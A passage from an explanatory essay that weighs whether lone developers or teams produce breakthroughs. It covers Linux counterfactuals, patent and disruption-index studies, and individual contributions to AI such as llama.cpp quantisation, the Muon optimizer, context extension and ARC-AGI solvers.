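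In *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (IPWatchdog, 2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson disputed Lemley's accounts of Edison, the Wright brothers and James Watt, among others. Lemley complained in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that their paper was full of insults. Their later reply, also published by IPWatchdog (2011), makes a better objection, that he relied on lists of simultaneous inventions without checking that the items were inventions or that they were simultaneous. Such lists include oxygen and evolution, which are not inventions.

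IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally* (2016) accuses Lemley of tacitly assuming that simultaneous inventors had made the same invention and were therefore interchangeable. This objection matters a great deal for software. Oxygen is the same gas whoever discovers it, so a second discoverer can fully replace the first, but two programmers who independently write a kernel will produce different kernels. For the tools in this section, the assumption is plainly false. Gopher and the Web appeared in the same year and did much the same job, but they differed in how people found things and in what their owners charged.

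### Which early choices last?

A difference between two rival tools hardly matters if later developers can easily correct it, and they often can. Torvalds warned in 1991 that his kernel depended on one family of chips, and in its early months he thought moving it to another was essentially impossible. By 1995 he had moved it himself, and other people moved it to more. Bored one day, he rewrote part of the kernel in a faster but less portable language, and somebody later rewrote it back. These choices were internal to Linux, so changing them didn't break anybody else's work.

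Choices that other people build on are much harder to change. Berners-Lee has said that the two slashes in web addresses were unnecessary, but billions of links now contain them. Nakamoto limited Bitcoin to about 21 million coins, and everyone who has bought one has a reason to oppose making more. In 2010 Nakamoto also capped each block at one megabyte, apparently as a precaution against abuse. The cap later restricted how many payments the system could handle, and users argued for years about whether to change it. In 2017 some of them left to start a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash.

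Licences last for a similar reason. Thousands of contributors own the copyright in their own parts of Linux, so changing its licence would require agreement from most of them, and some have died. But an early choice isn't always the founder's. Torvalds's original licence banned commercial use. In early 1992 he replaced it with GNU's General Public Licence (GPL), which lets anyone sell the software but requires those who distribute a changed version to share their source code. Contributors had pressed him to switch, and so had Wirzenius, who nagged him about it and went with him to hear Stallman speak in Helsinki. If Torvalds had kept his original licence, companies could not have sold Linux and might well have adopted something else.

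### A world without Linux

If Torvalds had not released Linux, the most likely substitute would have been 386BSD or one of the two projects that grew out of it, FreeBSD and NetBSD. Minix would not have taken its place, because its author, Andrew Tanenbaum, wanted to keep it small enough to teach from, and it didn't get a free licence until 2000. The Hurd was years behind. Its developers had worked on it for several years before they were ready, in November 1993, to accept a few selected outside volunteers.

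The length of the delay depends on what "usable" means:

| Stage | Linux | BSD substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts can run it | January 1992 (version 0.12) | July 1992 (386BSD 0.1) | BSD six months later |
| Developers call it version 1.0 | March 1994 | November 1993 (FreeBSD) | BSD four months earlier |
| Cautious companies can use it | March 1994 | November 1994 (FreeBSD 2.0) | BSD eight months later |

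The last row needs explaining. In 1992 the AT&T subsidiary that owned Unix sued a company selling a BSD system, claiming that the system contained AT&T's code. The dispute ended in early 1994, but FreeBSD's developers then had to replace the disputed parts, so a business could not rely on FreeBSD without legal worries until version 2.0. Torvalds had written his kernel from scratch, so the lawsuit didn't affect it.

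Going by these dates, without Linux enthusiasts would have waited about six months for a free kernel they could run, and companies less than a year for one their lawyers would accept. Either figure could be wrong. Linux's volunteers might have joined the BSD projects and sped them up, although 386BSD was bad at using volunteers. The Jolitzes kept development closed and rarely released new versions, and Torvalds heard that people had written three incompatible drivers for the same keyboard and screen. He had never tried 386BSD himself, however, and he warned Meta that the comparison might not be fair. AT&T might also have fought harder if BSD had been the only free Unix. If everything had gone badly, the wait could have been two or three years, but ten years is unlikely.

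Without Linux, a free kernel would have differed more in how companies shared it than in when it appeared. BSD's licence lets a company keep its improvements to the code secret, as Sony did with the FreeBSD code in its PlayStation 4. Makers of phones and servers could have done the same, and there might now be several private versions that don't work well together, as there were with commercial Unix in the 1980s. Or companies might have shared most of their changes anyway, as some FreeBSD contributors do, because keeping a private version up to date is expensive. Linux's licence, the GPL, probably made sharing more common, but nobody knows by how much.

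Some things would have been better if BSD had taken Linux's place. BSD's networking code was mature, while Linux's was new and sometimes terrible. Wirzenius recalls that Linux once sent out faulty data that crashed every Sun computer on the university's network, and the university banned it until Torvalds fixed the fault. Users would also have received a complete system from one group of developers. Torvalds supplied only a kernel, so other people had to combine it with GNU's tools and other software, and by 1993 there were several competing packages.

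By the counterfactual test, Torvalds had little effect on whether people got a free kernel in the 1990s, but he did have a considerable effect on the terms on which they got it. Steinberger's case looks similar, but the evidence for Torvalds is much stronger because substitutes for his kernel actually appeared, and we know when.

### Why famous names can't give a success rate

Torvalds, Berners-Lee and Nakamoto are listed here because they succeeded, so we can't use them to judge how likely one person working alone is to change computing. Adding PGP, Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, and Gnutella, an early file-sharing program, wouldn't help, because they were also chosen for their success.

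Torvalds made a similar observation in 1993. He said that the programs that had "made it" through cooperation over the internet had usually begun with one person who wrote something usable, which others then improved. He may well have been right about those programs, but he could not have known how many other people had written something usable and received no replies.

A list of famous tools can make lone developers look more likely to succeed than teams when they have only made more attempts. Suppose that 10,000 people start tools alone and 10 of the tools become famous, while 100 teams start tools and 5 become famous. Lone developers are then behind 10 of the 15 famous tools, or two-thirds, even though their chance of success was 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 20 for teams.

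Fame can also make a tool look more like one person's work than it was, because people remember one name per invention. Most accounts of the Web mention Berners-Lee, but few mention Pellow. The Jolitzes did much of the same work as Torvalds at about the same time, but most people who use computers have not heard of them.

The three cases show that one person can start something enormous. Estimating how often that happens requires a list compiled without knowing the results, such as every patent filed in a given year or every project on a code-sharing site, including the ones that failed.

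## Are individuals less likely than teams to produce breakthroughs?

Patent offices record every invention they protect, including the many that nobody goes on to use. Each patent names its inventors and cites earlier patents, so researchers can compare how often later patents cite the work of individuals and of teams. On this evidence, one person's invention is less likely to be a breakthrough than a team's, but the size of the gap depends on the kind of invention and on whom the individual has worked with before.

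### Half a million patents

*Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (Singh and Fleming, 2010) studied over half a million patented inventions. Individuals working alone were less likely than teams to produce a breakthrough and more likely to produce a particularly poor invention, especially if they were not affiliated with an organisation.

Singh and Fleming found that lone inventors were less likely than teams to produce breakthroughs and more likely to produce failures. This is evidence against the idea that lone inventors could be worse on average and still produce more of the very best inventions because their results varied more. That idea relied on earlier researchers' assumption that a higher chance of a breakthrough comes with a higher chance of failure.

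They suggest that teams have fewer failures because colleagues will argue against a bad idea before anybody pays to patent it, whereas someone who works alone has to judge her own ideas. They also suggest that teams benefit from varied knowledge. If inventing is largely a matter of combining existing ideas, a group that knows more has more combinations to try, and a few of them turn out very well. The data give this explanation some support, because part of the teams' advantage disappears after allowing for the variety of their members' technical experience and the number of people they had worked with outside the team. Variety of experience did relatively more to prevent failures, and outside contacts did relatively more to produce breakthroughs.

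Comparing an unaffiliated individual with a team inside an organisation probably overstates what teamwork adds by itself, though, because the organisation also provides laboratories, patent lawyers and colleagues who might cite the patent later. The comparison is still the more relevant one for someone like Steinberger, who had no employer, although few unaffiliated inventors are likely to have had as much money.

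### Inventions that are hard to divide

In *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021) examined when working alone is a disadvantage. They used 1.6 million utility patents, which protect how something works, and 198,000 design patents, which protect how it looks, all from 1985 to 2009. They also compared patents that inventors produced alone with those on which the same inventors led a team.

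Working alone lowered a utility patent's chance of being a breakthrough by about 0.8 percentage points, according to Chan and colleagues' online supplement. They counted a patent as a breakthrough if it was among the 5% most cited in its product class, so this was a reduction of roughly a sixth. The disadvantage was about the same for the top 1%. The result is not completely certain, because one check that used a different method of telling inventors apart gave an estimate in the opposite direction, with a much wider margin of error.

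For design patents, individuals had no evident disadvantage. Chan and colleagues think this is because a design is hard to divide. If one person changes the neck of a bottle, the body may no longer look right, so a team would have to discuss every change. A desktop computer is much easier to divide, because once people agree how the parts connect, one can work on the screen and another on the keyboard.

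To test this, they wrote a program that counted the distinct things described in each utility patent's claims, as a rough measure of how many parts the invention had. The individual's disadvantage was smaller for inventions with fewer parts, but it shrank slowly. By the supplement's figures, an inventor with an average history of collaboration would have no disadvantage only if the invention had roughly a tenth of the usual number of parts.

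Past collaboration helped lone inventors more than it helped teams, and lone inventors with enough of it could outperform teams on inventions that are hard to divide. Goizueta Business School's *Innovation* (2020), an article based on an interview with Chan, explains that former collaborators supply feedback and resources that an isolated inventor lacks. A team already has some of both among its members. An individual with good contacts can have her idea criticised and still make every decision herself. The "lone" inventors in these data may therefore include people who are the only name on a patent but have many others to ask for advice.

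Nobody has classified agent harnesses in this way, but they seem to be a mixture. The core is hard to divide, because a decision to let the agent run any command affects what its memory can safely contain and when it should ask for approval. The additions are easy to divide, since somebody can write a skill for OpenClaw without knowing how its gateway works. If Chan and colleagues' finding carries over to software, one person should be at little disadvantage in designing the core of a small harness, but at a greater disadvantage in building everything around it.

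OpenClaw fits this fairly well, since Steinberger designed the core and other people wrote tens of thousands of skills. But several of its worst security flaws came from the core, where a colleague might have challenged his decisions. One person may be faster than a team at designing something that can't be divided into separate tasks, but may also be more likely to leave a serious mistake in it.

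### Do small teams change direction more often?

A count of citations can't distinguish work that opens a new direction from work that improves on an old one. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), whose study Wu summarises in *Small Teams Disrupt*, tried to separate the two in more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They used a disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had devised:

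D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

For a given paper, the terms are:

- nᵢ, the number of later papers that cite it and none of the sources in its reference list;
- nⱼ, the number that cite both it and at least one of those sources;
- nₖ, the number that cite at least one of the sources but not the paper itself.

Suppose 12 later papers cite only the new paper, 4 cite it together with its sources, and 4 cite only the sources. Then D = (12 − 4)/20 = 0.4. The index runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means later researchers cite the paper but not its sources, and a negative score means they usually cite the two together.

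A low disruption score doesn't make a paper unimportant. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an early draft of the study, compares two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. Most papers that cited the first, on self-organised criticality, didn't cite its sources. The second reported the creation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a long-predicted state of matter. Later papers nearly always cited it alongside earlier work, but Wolfgang Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for creating the condensate.

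Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell as teams grew, in all three kinds of work. In the draft, solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but their papers were 72% more likely to be in the top 5% for disruption. This doesn't contradict Singh and Fleming, because a breakthrough can also improve on an existing idea. Individuals could produce fewer successes than teams and still account for a larger share of the changes in direction.

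The draft also reports that the pattern consistently did not hold in engineering and computing, an exception that matters for AI. Researchers in these fields publish mostly at conferences, but the database covered only journals.

### The dispute over the disruption index

The main criticism is that the score depends on the length of a paper's reference list. Suppose the imaginary paper above also cites a popular textbook. Of the 12 later papers that cited it but none of its original sources, 3 also cite the textbook, so they move from nᵢ to nⱼ. Another 180 papers that cite the textbook but are unrelated to the imaginary paper now count in nₖ. The score becomes (9 − 7)/200, or 0.01, so the paper goes from fairly disruptive to almost neutral even though nobody's opinion of it has changed.

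*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) found that the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s, and that disruption scores drifted towards zero as reference lists grew. Larger teams also cite more sources. When Petersen and colleagues adjusted for the number of references in 3 million papers, the effect of team size changed sign, with papers by ten authors scoring about 0.01 higher than papers by one. Their later paper, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), analysed 7.8 million articles and again found a tiny effect, which turned positive at eight authors. It also criticises Wu and colleagues for mostly reporting percentiles. Most papers have nearly the same score, so a trivial change in the score can move a paper past many others.

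Wu and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, and about two-thirds of the effect remained. But Petersen and colleagues point out that the Wu team's statistical checks left out the number of references, the variable in dispute.

Michael Park and colleagues, who used the index in 2023 to argue that science and technology were becoming less disruptive, gave a fuller defence of it. They tried other versions of the index, subtracted the number of references from nₖ, and compared real citation networks with randomly rewired ones. Petersen and colleagues answer that the subtraction hardly helps, because citing one popular source can add hundreds of papers to nₖ, while the correction subtracts only one for that source. The rewired networks keep every reference list at its original length, so comparing them with the real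 ones can't show how length affects the index.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (October 2026) took 47 million papers and randomly deleted references from those by larger teams until the lists were as short as those of single authors. Larger teams then appeared more disruptive than smaller ones, reversing the original relation. Huang and Xie also proposed a new score that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results, so a popular textbook among the references affects only its own comparison. The average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

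Huang and Xie tested whether the new score could pick out 1,469 papers that had won prizes or similar recognition. Given one of these papers and an ordinary one, the score ranked the recognised paper higher 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the award, compared with 26% to 79% for the old index.

That is impressive, but prizes reward importance, and the index was meant to measure whether readers drop a paper's older sources. Wu and colleagues count Ketterle's prize-winning paper as developing earlier ideas. The new score also rises with a paper's popularity. Suppose a paper has 10 citations, 8 from papers that don't cite a particular one of its references and 2 from papers that do, while 90 other papers cite only the reference. It scores (8 − 2)/100, or 0.06. With ten times as many citations in the same proportions, it would score (80 − 20)/190, or about 0.32, although readers would be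 no more inclined to drop the older source. Larger teams tend to get more citations, so some of their advantage may come from this.

Huang and Xie don't claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive. The evidence that small teams are more disruptive now seems weak, at least for scientific papers. Supporting the opposite claim, that larger teams are more disruptive, seems to require a measure that depends less on popularity.

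### Success rates and numbers of attempts

Even if individuals succeed less often, they could produce more breakthroughs in total by trying more often. If, for illustration, an attempt by a team inside an organisation were twice as likely to be a breakthrough as one by an unaffiliated individual, individuals would produce more breakthroughs only if they made more than twice as many attempts as the teams.

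Individuals don't produce nearly that many patents. Wu and colleagues report that 60% of US patents from 1976 to 2014 had more than one inventor. At the assumed ratio, individuals would have produced a quarter of the breakthroughs if all sole inventors had been unaffiliated and all teams had belonged to an organisation. Many sole inventors had employers, so the unaffiliated share would be lower.

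Counting breakthroughs per person instead of per attempt gives a different answer. Five people could either form a team or make one attempt each. At the same two-to-one ratio in the team's favor per attempt, their separate attempts would yield 2.5 times as many breakthroughs as the team (5 divided by 2). Two people would do equally well either way. This assumes that each person could finish an invention alone in the time the team takes, which is unrealistic for a jet engine but often realistic for a small program.

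Patent data also cover only inventions that someone thought worth the cost of a patent. When starting a project costs almost nothing, people try ideas they would once have dropped, and the average attempt probably gets worse. Individuals would then need even more attempts to match teams, and if AI raises the number of projects tenfold, breakthroughs may increase by much less. User demand may also limit breakthroughs. The number of patents in the top 5% doubles whenever the total doubles, but users won't adopt twice as many personal agents just because twice as many exist.

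### What patents miss about free software

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. Developers who publish their code for anyone to copy seldom have a reason to pay for that right, so much free software is missing from patent data. Most of the patents Chan and colleagues studied also date from before GitHub existed, when individuals had far fewer ways to find users and helpers.

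Patent citations would be a poor guide to free software even if every project had a patent. Nvidia built NemoClaw using OpenClaw's code, and a patent database wouldn't necessarily record that. Novelty is also a problem, because OpenClaw mostly combined ideas that already existed.

Wu and colleagues' GitHub data, from 2011 to 2014, are a closer match but have serious weaknesses. GitHub has no citations, so they used forks, which are copies of a project's code that a programmer saves to work on. They counted one project as citing another if a core member of the first forked the second while working on the first, even if the copied code had nothing to do with that work. Only 26,900 of 16 million projects are in the resulting network, so the data can't show how often individuals or teams fail. Of the projects in the network, 69% scored exactly 1, the maximum. A project with no recorded sources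 automatically gets that score once another project cites it, which may explain many of these results.

The GitHub data also don't show who started a project. A patent normally names the inventors, whereas Wu and colleagues counted the programmers who had contributed more than average, no matter when they joined. By that method, OpenClaw would now count as the work of a large team, although Steinberger wrote the first release alone. Popular projects attract contributors, so some of the success credited to large teams in such data must have come before those teams formed.

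## What have individuals added to AI itself?

OpenClaw changed what people do with models, but Steinberger did not change the models themselves. Since 2023, other individuals have changed how people run models at home, how companies train them and how much text a model can take in at once. They published their work as code, blog posts and forum messages instead of patents, so it is usually possible to see who adopted it and how soon someone else surpassed it.

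### Running a model on a laptop

In February 2023 Meta released a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers, and the parameters soon leaked onto the internet. Even the smallest version was too big for most home computers. It had about 7 billion parameters of 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so a computer needed about 14 gigabytes (GB) of free memory to hold them all.

In March 2023, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov got round this with llama.cpp, inference software that used quantisation (storing each parameter in fewer bits). At 4 bits each, 7 billion parameters take up 28 billion bits, or 3.5 GB. In *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, Willison (2026) recalls running the 7-billion-parameter model on his laptop one night and a larger one the next morning. Gerganov wrote in his own notes that he had "hacked" the program "in an evening" and had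 no idea whether it worked correctly.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software has to choose them well. In its basic format, llama.cpp divides the parameters into blocks of 32 and gives each block its own scale. If the parameter furthest from zero in a block is −0.8, the scale is 0.1, and the software stores every parameter in the block as a whole number of tenths from −8 to 7. A parameter of 0.33 becomes 3, which the software later reads back as 0.3. The scales add 16 bits per block, or half a bit per parameter, so the real file is closer to 3.9 GB. Rounding to 4 bits makes the model worse, but usually only slightly.

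A smaller file also makes the model faster, because the computer has to read nearly all the parameters from memory for each token it generates. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second could produce at most about 7 tokens a second from the 14 GB version and about 28 from the 3.5 GB version.

Gerganov added a small program that ran on an ordinary processor and didn't need a large machine-learning toolkit. He could write it quickly because he had already built the underlying library, ggml, for a speech recognition program. He didn't invent quantisation, since researchers had compressed large models to 4 bits in 2022, and another hobbyist was doing the same to LLaMA for graphics cards in the same month as Gerganov.

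Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models at home, both used llama.cpp as their engine. Gerganov started a company, ggml.ai, in 2023 with money from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. On February 20, 2026, he and his team joined Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) calls llama.cpp "the fundamental building block for local inference" and promises that the team will keep working on it full time. Although employers can be expected to praise new staff, Hugging Face had evidently thought the software important for some time, because two of the project's core contributors already worked there.

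Gerganov is more critical of how well local models work. In a comment that Willison reproduced in March 2026, he said that they depend on a long chain of fragile components from different developers, and that what a user sees is very probably still broken somewhere along that chain.

### A faster way to train

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. The rule for making each adjustment is called an optimizer. For about ten years the standard optimizer was Adam or, later, its variant AdamW. Many researchers tried to replace it. In the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), one mathematician described their papers as a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses".

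Muon, an algorithm for training neural networks that Keller Jordan published in 2024, is one of the few such proposals to have caught on. It came out of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, using code that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had made public.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Adam treats each grid as one long list and adjusts every number separately, whereas Muon works out the adjustment for the grid as a whole. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, gives a simplified version, which amounts to two steps:

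Mₜ = βMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η · NS(Mₜ)

Here Wₜ is the grid of parameters, and Gₜ is the gradient, a grid showing how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error. The momentum, Mₜ, is a running total of gradients in which older ones fade at a rate set by β, and η is the step size.

NS is the part that makes Muon different. Any matrix M equals UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains a strength for each. Muon keeps the directions and sets every strength to roughly 1, so the update becomes approximately UVᵀ. If the momentum has a strength of 8 in one direction and 0.5 in another, an optimizer that followed it directly would move the parameters 16 times as far in the first direction, while Muon moves them about equally far in both. This seems to help because a few strong directions would otherwise outweigh weaker ones that the model also needs to learn, though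 researchers still disagree about the full explanation. *Memory-Efficient Subspace Optimization with Residual Correction* (2026) calls the result the "matrix sign" of the momentum, because it resembles replacing every positive number with 1.

Computing U and V exactly is slow on AI chips. Muon instead uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, which repeats a formula that needs only multiplication and addition, operations the chips do very fast. The textbook formula turns a strength x into 1.5x − 0.5x³. Applying it repeatedly to 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Muon first shrinks the whole matrix so that no strength is above 1, then applies a faster but less exact formula of the same kind five times.

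Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon* that the Muon optimizer trained a model to the level of the smallest GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, 1.35 times as fast as the previous record. It also cut the record for learning CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 chip. PyTorch, which maintains a widely used machine-learning toolkit, reports a gain of about 25% over the AdamW optimizer for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Muon also needs less memory because it stores one running total per parameter, while Adam stores two.

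Jordan's figure of 1.35 is a better estimate of what Muon itself added than the total fall in the contest record. The Simons Foundation reports that the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.23 minutes, a factor of nearly 37, but dozens of other improvements by many people contributed to that.

### From a contest to a trillion parameters

An optimizer that works on a small model may well perform poorly on a large one. Liu and 27 co-authors, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tested this for Muon in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). They found that Muon needed weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero, and a correction to the size of the update for each matrix. They estimated that, with these changes, Muon was about twice as computationally efficient as AdamW, and they used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters.

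Less than a year after Jordan's contest entry, Moonshot used a variant of Muon called MuonClip to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. The Chinese company Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and for GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, and DeepSeek released a model trained with Muon in 2026.

The gain at that scale is less certain. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival method, estimated that Muon's extra calculations could take around 24 seconds per step in a run the size of Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters. Jordan had predicted an overhead of 0.5%. *Dion*'s estimate assumed the chips would duplicate much of the work, and companies have since trained bigger models with Muon, so the overhead is evidently manageable. *Gram Newton-Schulz* nevertheless confirms that each step takes more computation than with AdamW, although training needs fewer steps. *Towards Understanding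 the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) adds that Muon is typically faster only early in training, and suggests switching to AdamW later. A twofold saving may therefore be too optimistic for a long run.

Muon was also the work of an informal team led by Jordan, rather than of one person. The recommended citation lists seven authors. Two of them, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, had worked on the theory and suggested the Newton–Schulz step. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues had tried a similar treatment of updates in 2022, using a slower exact calculation, but hardly anyone adopted it. Robert Gower's group at the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, later found better coefficients for the Newton–Schulz step. Jordan now works for OpenAI.

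People outside the large companies could compete because the experiments were cheap. One attempt at the CIFAR-10 record takes less than three seconds on a chip that anyone can rent for a few dollars an hour, and a run matching the largest GPT-2 cost Jordan's group $175. The contest also made the results easy to check. Jordan didn't think a paper full of good-looking results showed whether an optimizer worked, and in a remark that varunneal reproduced, he wrote, "I only trust speedruns." A company that might have ignored an unknown author's paper could run the code itself.

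### Making models read longer texts

LLaMA's context was only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Beyond that, its output turned to nonsense because of how it records the order of words. LLaMA rotates pairs of numbers inside each token's representation by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly and others slowly, like the hands of a clock. After position 2,048, the slower pairs reach angles that never came up in training.

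In June 2023 a hobbyist calling himself kaiokendev described a fix he had found while adapting LLaMA for role-play and fiction. It multiplies every position by L/L′, where L is the old limit and L′ is the new one. To go from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, the software divides each position by four, so token 8,000 gets position 2,000, within the model's original range. The model then needs a little more training to handle fractional positions.

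Researchers at Meta published the same method that month in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023). They had found it independently, heard about kaiokendev's post just before their release, and credited it as concurrent work. They also extended the context window further, to 32,768 tokens, on models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Kaiokendev was ahead by days at most, so without him people would have had the method at almost the same time.

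Other hobbyists had a longer-lasting influence by improving on it. The Reddit user bloc97 pointed out that dividing every position by four also slows the fast hands, which makes it harder for the model to tell neighbouring words apart. Slowing the fast hands very little and the slow ones a lot works better. Bloc97, whose real name is Bowen Peng, developed this idea with Jeffrey Quesnelle and others into *YaRN* (2023). By then Peng and Quesnelle were publishing as Nous Research, a group of open-model enthusiasts that later became a company.

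*PoSE* (2023), by a separate group, compared the three methods. The Reddit version's text predictions became much worse at around 16,000 tokens, while YaRN's kept improving as the context grew. The method in the original post was not quite good enough, but it led within months to YaRN, which DeepSeek and Alibaba later used in their models.

### Competing with the laboratories on puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of tests made of coloured-grid puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. On February 3, 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, announced that a system by Johan Land had solved 72.9% of the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was next with 54.2%.

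In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) gives his affiliation as "Independent Researcher". He built a harness around rented models (GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) instead of training his own. The harness collects up to 29 attempts at each puzzle by showing the models the grids as text or as pictures, or by asking them to write a program that produces the answer. Three calls to GPT-5.2 then compare all the attempts, including the reasoning behind them, and choose the two guesses that the rules allow.

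Land considers the comparison step essential, because on hard puzzles most of the attempts often share the same mistake. On one puzzle, 20 attempts gave one of two wrong answers, and the judges picked the only correct attempt. But across the 167 questions in the public puzzles, the step added only about eight correct answers. The system answered 128 correctly, and by Land's own figures, picking the two most common answers would have produced about 120. Most of the score came from making many varied attempts with the best available models.

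He also depended on the companies that owned those models. During his own test, 84% of his calls to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors. For the official test, a privacy setting at OpenAI prevented GPT-5.2 from running its own code. Each full run on the public puzzles cost about $2,400, so he ran the final version only once and couldn't say how much the score would vary.

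Land led for nine days, until Google's improved Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on February 12. He had submitted his system on December 15, so he may really have been ahead for about two months. Two weeks after Google's result, Imbue (2026), an AI company, reported 95% with its own harness on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $8.71 per puzzle compared with Land's $38.99. Imbue's score is self-reported, and ARC Prize cautions on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* that it can't verify such scores. Land expected to lose the lead and wrote that his contribution was the design, not the score.

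Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau took almost the opposite approach and trained her own model, with only 7 million parameters. She works at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, and two Canadian research bodies, Mila and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, provided computing. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that training on the ARC puzzles took four H100 chips about three days. That is about 288 chip-hours, which would cost less than $1,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

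Her Tiny Recursive Model starts with a puzzle, a rough answer and a set of working notes, all stored as numbers. A two-layer network updates the notes six times and then revises the answer. It runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. Reusing this small network gives the model some of the power of a much deeper one. The design simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier 27-million-parameter system by another group.

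Her model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and 4.9%, and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8% and 1.3%. These comparisons made the paper famous, but they are a little unfair because the larger models can also write letters and code, whereas hers can only solve the type of puzzle it was trained on. Two systems in her own table scored higher than her model. xAI's Grok-4 reached 66.7% and 16.0%, and a custom system built on Grok-4 reached 79.6% and 29.4%.

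That custom system was also the work of one person, Jeremy Berman. ARC Prize later gave runner-up awards to papers by him and by Eric Pang, another sole author. On this test, individuals who rented a large model did far better than one who trained a small model, but their scores depended on the company's next release. The Tiny Recursive Model doesn't depend on a company's releases, and other researchers have extended it, for example in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026). So far it has influenced research more than products.

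### Whose models do people download?

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, provide something close to a census of open-model downloads. They studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. To avoid counting automated downloads, they allowed one per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. For many results they also ignored downloads of any model more than a year old, since outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. They had people label the most popular models by hand, including the type of developer:

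| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |

Individuals more than doubled their share of downloads and overtook companies. Most of the change came in 2023, after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator that hobbyists could cheaply adapt to particular styles. The increase has since stopped. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, unaffiliated users had 33.8% of downloads, while two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, together had 14%.

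But people sometimes upload models they didn't make. One user, Bingsu, had 5.3% of all downloads over the whole period, more than Facebook or OpenAI. All of those downloads were of two collections of files for one Stable Diffusion add-on that repairs faces in pictures. One collection, with 2.4% of all downloads, was a copy of other people's models. The add-on fetches these files automatically, so many of the people who downloaded them probably never chose to.

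"Unaffiliated" is also a loose category, because it describes the account and not the person. Another leading user, lllyasviel, is Lvmin Zhang, who created the popular image-control tool ControlNet with two colleagues while he was a doctoral student at Stanford. When someone compresses, or quantises, a company's model and uploads it, researchers can credit the downloads to either the company or the uploader. That choice matters more as quantised models spread, from almost none of the downloads in 2022 to 12.2% in 2025. Groups that mainly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

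The figures therefore show that individuals distribute and adapt a large share of open models, but they don't show that individuals train them. Open models are also the smaller part of the market. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models, which people can use only through their owners' services, account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

### Which changes lasted?

Individuals have changed inference software, training methods and ways of adapting existing models. None of them trained a general-purpose model that could compete with the best. Gerganov, kaiokendev and Land all started from models that companies had paid to train, and Jordan's group needed Moonshot's computers to show that Muon worked at scale.

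How long a lead lasted depended mostly on whether other people built on the work. Anyone with a newer model could beat Land's score without reading his code. Developers who wanted to run a model at home had little reason to compete with llama.cpp, because they could use it for free and improve it. It is still widely used after more than three years. Muon has lasted two years so far. Prime Intellect, a company that has set AI agents to work on Jordan's optimizer contest, describes Muon as the usual starting point for new entries.

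Muon was a lasting contribution, but Jordan kept no advantage from it, because once he had published it, Moonshot could use it as freely as he could. The companies with the largest training bills had the most to save by using it.

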